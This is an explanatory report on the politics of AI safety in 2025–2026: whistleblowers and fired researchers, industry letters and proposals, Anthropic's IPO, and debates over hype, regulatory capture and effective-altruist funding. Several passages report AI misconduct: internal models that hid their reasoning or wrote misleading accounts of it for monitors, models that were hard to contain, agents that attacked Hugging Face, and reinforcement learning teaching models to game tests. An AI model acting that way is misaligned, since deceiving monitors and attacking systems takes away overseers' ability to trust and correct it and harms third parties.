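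Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) in August that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's lobbying and communications staff had gained more say over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, resigned in October and made a similar complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to be more persuasive from outside the industry, because people often dismiss its warnings as hype.

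People who resign over safety are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, so their accounts may make the company look worse than it was. But several of them independently described the same restrictions on speaking and publishing, and OpenAI's agreements with departing staff confirm part of what they said. The departures also had some value as warnings, because Kokotajlo and Brundage could describe the company from experience, which outside critics could not.

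Some people who left OpenAI continued to build AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Others put pressure on OpenAI from outside. In April 2025, nine former employees were among more than 30 experts who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit parent's control over it, according to Goldman (2025). Unlike OpenAI's own safety staff, these officials had the legal power to block the plan. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

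On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

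OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific.

Korbak said the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection, and according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

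Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, but an employee may also break a rule for a good cause. Either way, the case shows a weakness in the plan to make companies safer from within, because outside evaluators depend on staff who talk to them frankly. Staff who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may become more guarded, and the researchers feared this had already happened.

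### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing such progress.

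An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

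Few of the signatories seem to have wanted an immediate halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less careful rivals. A neutral body backed by governments could check that every company followed the same rules.

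The letter is good evidence that insiders can organise across companies and that concern reaches senior management. Outsiders probably could not have got the chief scientists of three rival companies to sign the same request. But the signatories also conceded much of what campaigners for a halt had been saying, since they asked governments for a restraint that their own employers could not provide. The request was also cautious, because it committed no company to anything and a government could support research into such tools for years without ever using them.

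### Company proposals for limits and laws

Anthropic had already refused to let the American government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in response. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The episode supports the claim that a leading company can set an example. But the dispute was about how customers use a model, and it is easier for a company to stay in the race after refusing a customer than after refusing to train its next model.

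Anthropic's influence on legislation has been more controversial. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Since the main fear is of systems that behave well until it is too late, a court might never see evidence of the danger in time.

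The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. A company that understands the technology can help legislators avoid unworkable rules, but it would also be subject to the rules it proposes. Outside critics apparently influenced Anthropic's decision to rewrite the provision, and they could do so only because someone had leaked the draft.

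OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, argued both for building smarter AI and for limiting how far it may surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. In a short commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Limits that rise can still slow companies down, but only if somebody can refuse to raise them.

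The proposal relies on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is when it predicts the next fragment of text. Models learn to make these predictions in the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki wanted companies to stay below a first limit on capability until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

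Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He pointed out that the companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. A limit on loss would also leave out reinforcement learning, which takes place after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Companies that could not improve text prediction would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thought that might be more dangerous.

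The objection is strong because reinforcement learning also teaches models to game their tests. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject names anyone to check the figures. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had delayed training for a recent model too. Companies can therefore slow down for a time without a law requiring it, but these companies chose when to stop and restart, and outsiders learned about it afterwards.

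### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Six days before OpenAI published its proposal, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these faults could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

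Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

Anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff holds these views, and worried people may be more eager to talk to a reporter. But the companies' leaders had said similar things in public. In September, the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

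Some staff proposed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an unreleased OpenAI model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Internal use could also speed up AI research while the public saw less of the danger.

These reports bear on Anthropic's 2023 promise to sound the alarm if the problem looked insoluble. Amodei, who wants to slow development but not stop it, can say without contradicting himself that the evidence suggests the problem is hard but not hopeless. But his company decides what the evidence means, and by November 2026 it had more money at stake in that decision than ever before.

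### Who gains from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. The offering came to about $81 billion, more than 14,000 times what MIRI had expected to spend in 2024.

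At that valuation, someone with one ten-thousandth of the company had shares worth $175 million. The people who stand to gain include the founders and many early employees, some of whom came from effective altruism. Karnofsky joined the staff in 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The early investors Tallinn and Moskovitz may gain too. FTX will not, because its bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in 2024 to repay its customers.

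Much of this wealth may go to charity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had promised shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had agreed to match their gifts. A founder with 1% of the company would have held about $17.5 billion after the first day of trading. Giving away 80% would still leave $3.5 billion, so the founders keep a very large personal interest in the company.

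It also gives charities an interest in the company. If a treaty stopped the training of new models and the share price fell, a charity expecting a gift of shares would receive less. That charity might evaluate Anthropic's models or campaign for stricter laws. The interest could affect even honest staff, who may find it easier to work on problems that their donors also consider important. A group that wants to close the companies down may find fewer donors among the companies' shareholders.

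The conflict can also affect grant-makers who own no shares themselves, though less directly. Moskovitz, for example, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. People who move between grant-making and the companies may also have to judge the work of former colleagues and friends.

A financial interest does not determine what someone will do. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, has campaigned against building superintelligence. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up OpenAI shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. But these are individual cases, and few people face such a choice in public. Shareholders who advise governments or award grants could reduce the problem by disclosing what they own, selling it, or leaving decisions about the company to others. An employee who opposes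 a halt may have good reasons, but the public can weigh them only if it knows what a halt would cost that person.

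## Whether the warnings serve the AI companies or obstruct them

People who distrust the warnings about AI disagree about whether the warnings help or hurt the industry. Some think that talk of extinction advertises the technology, distracts the public from the harm AI already does, and helps the biggest companies win rules that shut out competitors. Others think that rich donors have built a network of researchers, journalists and officials to spread fear and hold AI back.

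Each charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect, and evidence for one doesn't settle the other. A researcher may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still help an employer's sales by saying so. A company may exaggerate the danger to impress customers and frighten them instead.

### Fear as advertising

In their 2025 book "The AI Con", the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that warnings of doom help advertise AI. They say that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance both assume that companies are on the way to building a superhuman mind. Bender and Hanna think that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for a collection of different products, and that language models imitate human writing without understanding it. In their view, a warning that such a program could end the world makes it seem more capable than it is and takes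 attention away from harms such as biased decisions and badly paid data work.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had called this general pattern "criti-hype" in 2021, meaning criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but predicts disasters instead of the promised benefits. His claim is about the effect of such criticism, since a critic may intensely dislike the company and still spread its boasts.

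AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, adds an argument about incentives. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that the risk of extinction costs a company nothing in the near term. If superintelligence stays under control, profits continue, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on the distant danger and look responsible while avoiding questions about energy use or chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. This works for research but not for a halt to training, which would cost a company money at once. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

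Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but they think that counting future people, as Bostrom does in "Astronomical Waste", will always push present harms aside. The difficulty remains even if we count only people now alive, because a 1% chance of killing all eight billion of them amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The disagreement is mostly about the 1% figure. AlgorithmWatch objects that such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

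The claim about distraction is easier to check. "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Such experiments cannot show whether the warnings divert legislators' time or donors' money. Loi and colleagues count $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment. Some of that might otherwise have gone to work on present harms, but a donor who cares most about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

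The main reply to the charge that the warnings are advertising is that they are much older than the products. The Singularity Institute turned to safety in about 2003, when it had nothing to sell and ChatGPT was nearly two decades away. AI companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they can still profit from a belief that other people hold sincerely. Warnings about superintelligence persuaded some founders and investors that the technology was possible and enormously important. When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, it drew far more press attention than a modest text generator would normally have received.

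The warnings may be poor advertising to the wider public. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained in August 2026 that Dario Amodei's warnings had turned Americans against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the main cause was a "crisis of trust", and that the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Baker's complaint is the reverse of Bender and Hanna's, but both could be partly correct, because a claim that impresses engineers and investors may alarm people who live near a proposed data centre.

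### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it instead. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", using an economist's story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was harmful, and bootleggers supported the ban because it let them sell alcohol illegally at a profit. Andreessen compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists, and compared the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free software. He suspected that some of the campaigners were also motivated by money, but the theory holds even if all of them are sincere.

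David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a stronger accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

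Sacks's word "strategy" implies a motive, but he later withdrew part of that claim. On a podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but called its policies regulatory capture "regardless", because they would create barriers that new companies could not overcome. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that shares his criticism, published the remarks. Sacks objected most to a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release a model or sell advanced chips.

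The effect he describes is possible, because large companies can spread a fixed cost over more sales. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the rule would cost it about 0.015% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half of its revenue. If the law exempts small companies, the start-up pays nothing and has the advantage instead.

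Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. California's 2025 law on advanced models, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies are exempt from those duties, but a start-up that grew enough to challenge Anthropic would lose the exemption. Sacks also fears long queues for testing, which he compares to the waits at American driving-licence offices. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model.

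Companies have also fought strict rules. OpenAI opposed a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that spends heavily against candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI says that Brockman acted privately and that the company does not direct the fund. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports restrictions. These donations went to opposite sides, so it is hard to speak of one industry plan.

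A company can resist strict rules and lobby for convenient ones, so its opposition to one law does not rule out regulatory capture through another. Anthropic's leaked bill gives some support to the suspicion of capture, because safety advocates thought it was weak. But the bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model, which is close to the opposite of the permission system Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting.

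### A funded network against AI

In November 2025, less than a month after accusing Anthropic of exploiting fear for profit, Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a halt. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement works from the top down.

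The part about money is largely right, and much of the funding is public knowledge. Some of the money pays for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since it started a digital media programme in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the creators it funds mostly post about other subjects, and their videos do not always mention the most extreme dangers. Viewers might not realise that an organisation with a strong position on superintelligence helped pay for a video.

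Funders have also placed people in government. Loi and colleagues, who are not allies of Sacks, report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave the movement access to an important office, but it is weaker evidence that the movement created Heinrich's interest in AI, because he had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

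Sacks made the larger claim that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. Stanford University's "AI Index 2025" gives the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. The American movement's donors probably spent less on Dutch opinion than on American opinion, so something else probably explains most of the gap between China and the United States.

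Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, people's fears are also a poor match for the campaign, whose donors paid to spread fear of extinction. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both.

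Wang (2026) makes a more detailed version of the charge in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang argues that effective altruists planned to use the Hugging Face attack and the July 2026 employees' letter to win support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Steven Adler, another Guidelight leader, donated to a political committee that gets most of its funding from Anthropic through another group.

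These ties are real, but some of them prove little. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from a fund backed by Bankman-Fried, but his companies collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley worked at Longview. Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI, so he had his own reasons to support a letter from AI employees. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to have made them sign against their judgement. Organisers can choose a letter's wording and timing and collect signatures from people who already agree.

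Wang also reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Donations from an AI company would fit the theory of regulatory capture better than they would fit a campaign to stop AI. The attack alone is enough to explain the timing, since Lieu cited it in his press release.

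Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a left-wing version of the complaint about money, accusing effective altruists of claiming to help distant strangers while directing more and more of their money to one another. This could be true even if there were no campaign against AI. It would mean people in the movement depend on each other for income and so have a reason to avoid offending each other.

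Opponents of regulation also pay for persuasion. Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 for a single TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat, according to reporting by Taylor Lorenz described in Obsolete. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, also linked the group to two accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent messages, so some alarming talk about AI may have come from people who wanted to discredit the warnings.

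### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

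His argument was narrower than these lines suggest. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse either of faking it. He thought researchers could see the danger but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would. This is hard to reconcile with his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he considered the race itself irresponsible. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify continuing.

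Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

The post reached an audience that earlier warnings had not. It had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. For comparison, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million in two days for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. X counts views rather than people, so one person can account for several.

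Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and covers a longer period than Coxon's, which ended with the current decade. Still, his agreement is good evidence for Coxon's claim about what some insiders believe.

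American politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, so Coxon probably gave him an occasion to act but did not change his mind. Cruz and Sanders agreed that the danger was frightening, but this did not mean that they agreed on a law.

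### Claims that others planned it

Some people suspected that Coxon had not acted alone. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, used the word "psy-op", a military term for an operation designed to change what people think. A week after the resignation, Pinsker (2026) applied the idea to "AI doomerism" in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media. The word implies an organiser and a plan, so anyone who uses it needs evidence of both.

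Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, had disputed the Singularity Institute's argument in 2010. In September, he wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that he thinks Coxon already held these views when he entered the industry, whereas newspapers had described a programmer who became alarmed by his work. He notes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to use technology in politics, and that the college had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, he adds, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

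Goertzel's source for the scholarship is the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. He admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records for individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is right, the grant shows only that Coxon was connected to the movement four years earlier. Goertzel says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", so his complaint is mainly about how Coxon presented himself and who may have helped him.

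The "playbook" in Goertzel's title is 80,000 Hours' advice to take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within. Coxon's career doesn't fit that advice well, because 80,000 Hours warns against work that mainly makes AI more powerful, as pretraining does. Four months would also have been little time to change Anthropic from within. The advice Goertzel describes is to stay and influence the company, which counts against a reply he could make, that the aim was to resign in public later.

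Coxon's old ties to effective altruism would be strong evidence of an organised campaign only if someone acting independently would be unlikely to have them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who resigned as part of a campaign would have such ties, as would 60% of those who resigned over extinction on their own. By Bayes' theorem, a tie would then multiply the odds of a campaign by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and a 20% suspicion would rise to 25%. The movement has funded so much work on AI risk that 60% may be realistic, though a lower figure would make the tie stronger evidence.

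Coxon did plan some of the publicity. He gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo points out, and told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Someone who wants to be heard might do this with no help except from a reporter. Messages from before 8 September in which Coxon and an advocacy group agreed on the date or wording of his post would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

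Obsolete dismisses the suspicion, arguing that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better public image. This is a strong argument against the idea that money bought the reaction. It is less relevant to the original announcement, since an organisation can plan a post without controlling how many people read it.

### How the facts fit the charges

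| Fact | Fear as advertising | Regulatory capture | Organised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings began long before the products | Counts against it as the original motive | Counts against it as the original motive | Fits, but so would an independent movement |
| Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares | Counts against a financial motive | Counts against a financial motive | Fits, as does acting alone |
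| Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence | Makes the technology sound powerful and the company unprepared | Could support a call for rules | Shows shared belief, not planning |
| Sanders proposed a pause | A pause would stop the company's next product | A pause would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors | Fits the network's aims |
| Donors funded videos and a Senate fellowship | Little bearing | Little bearing | Strong support for funding, weaker for control |

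Coxon's OpenAI shares complicate the second row slightly, because they might rise in value if people concluded that OpenAI's technology was immensely powerful. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with human life and had encouraged politicians who wanted to restrain it, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to raise the share price.

Investors did not treat the episode as a disaster for his other employer, Anthropic, whose record share sale went ahead ten weeks after the resignation. Fear may have helped convince them that AI was powerful, or they may have ignored the fear and looked at the revenue. A reputation for danger has also lost the company business. In June the White House had invoked national security powers to take two of its models offline, according to The Next Web.

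Neither theory explains well why Coxon's post spread so much further than Leike's. Both men had worked at leading companies and made similar claims, and the movement already had plenty of money in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed. In early 2026, polls found for the first time that a majority opposed data centres. In the first three months of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies had a reason to share a warning from one of their employees, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

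Chance may also have played a part. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which hearing a belief repeated makes it seem more plausible, so people repeat it more. A small early advantage, such as one famous account sharing a post at the right moment, can then produce an enormous difference in reach. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

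## Whether safety advocates and AI builders share one ideology

Émile Torres blames the people who warned about AI for the race to build it, and thinks the worldview they share with the builders explains the connection. According to Torres, both groups want technology to carry people, or the machines that succeed them, to a kind of paradise, and disagree mainly about how to get there. They could share these beliefs even if no donor had organised anything.

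### The TESCREAL paper

Torres developed the idea with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In April 2024 they published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal First Monday. The acronym stands for seven ideologies, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes and dates roughly as follows:

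| Letters | Ideology | Main idea | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Word 1957, movement late 1980s |
| E | Extropianism | Intelligence and life can expand without limit, helped by free markets | 1988 |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will change the world too fast for people to follow | 1991 |
| C | Cosmism | Machine minds and uploaded human minds should spread out and remake the universe | 2010 |
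| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and AI matters enormously | 2009 |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should guide efforts to do good | 2011 |
| L | Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything else | Late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), who summarizes their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on writings by leading figures in the field, journalists' investigations of projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

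The same people were involved in several of the movements in the acronym. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped shape effective altruism and longtermism, while Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Goertzel, the main cosmist, worked for Yudkowsky's institute and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Shane Legg, who later helped found DeepMind, had suggested the term to him.

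Safety advocates and AI builders also share funders. Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million and also backed DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin were among MIRI's largest donors. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Governments later acted on the idea, and from 1909 until 1979 California forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Supporters of this second wave say they reject the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this,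 citing the community's preoccupation with IQ and its support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, because it has no defined job. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. They also think that talk of saving humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harm to workers, users and the environment. They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds the beliefs they describe, or has even heard of them.

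### Race and the safety literature

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro use this history to explain why AI safety researchers write so little about racism. They also draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as the model of a human being. Silva and Oduro reason that safety researchers who inherited this view would treat harm to Black people as a lesser problem called "bias".

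They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, judging each by its title and abstract. The share of safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

The sorting rules produced part of this result. Each paper could have only one main subject, and Silva and Oduro put discrimination under ethics, and loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper mainly about racist errors would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Silva and Oduro chose a definition of safety that institutions already use, so the count shows how narrow that definition is, but not that eugenics made it narrow, because two fields that had divided the work between them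 would produce much the same figures.

Their point about company rules doesn't depend on the sorting. Most leading developers have written frameworks that list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. These usually cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most omit racial discrimination, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. A safety researcher could accept this criticism, and ask developers to add racial discrimination to their frameworks, without accepting the history behind it.

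### Whether they share ancestors

The earliest organisations clearly share an ancestry. Yudkowsky's institute grew out of Extropian circles, and DeepMind found its first investor through the institute's conference. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the whole movement to the early 1990s.

Torres also makes the stronger claim, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, that nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligence without all seven ideologies. The dates count against this. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, the year DeepMind started. Effective altruism got its name a year later, and philosophers set out longtermism systematically only in 2019, four years after OpenAI was founded. Some of the ideas are older than their names, as "Astronomical Waste" shows. But transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and the involvement of some of Yudkowsky's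 readers seem enough to explain the founding of DeepMind.

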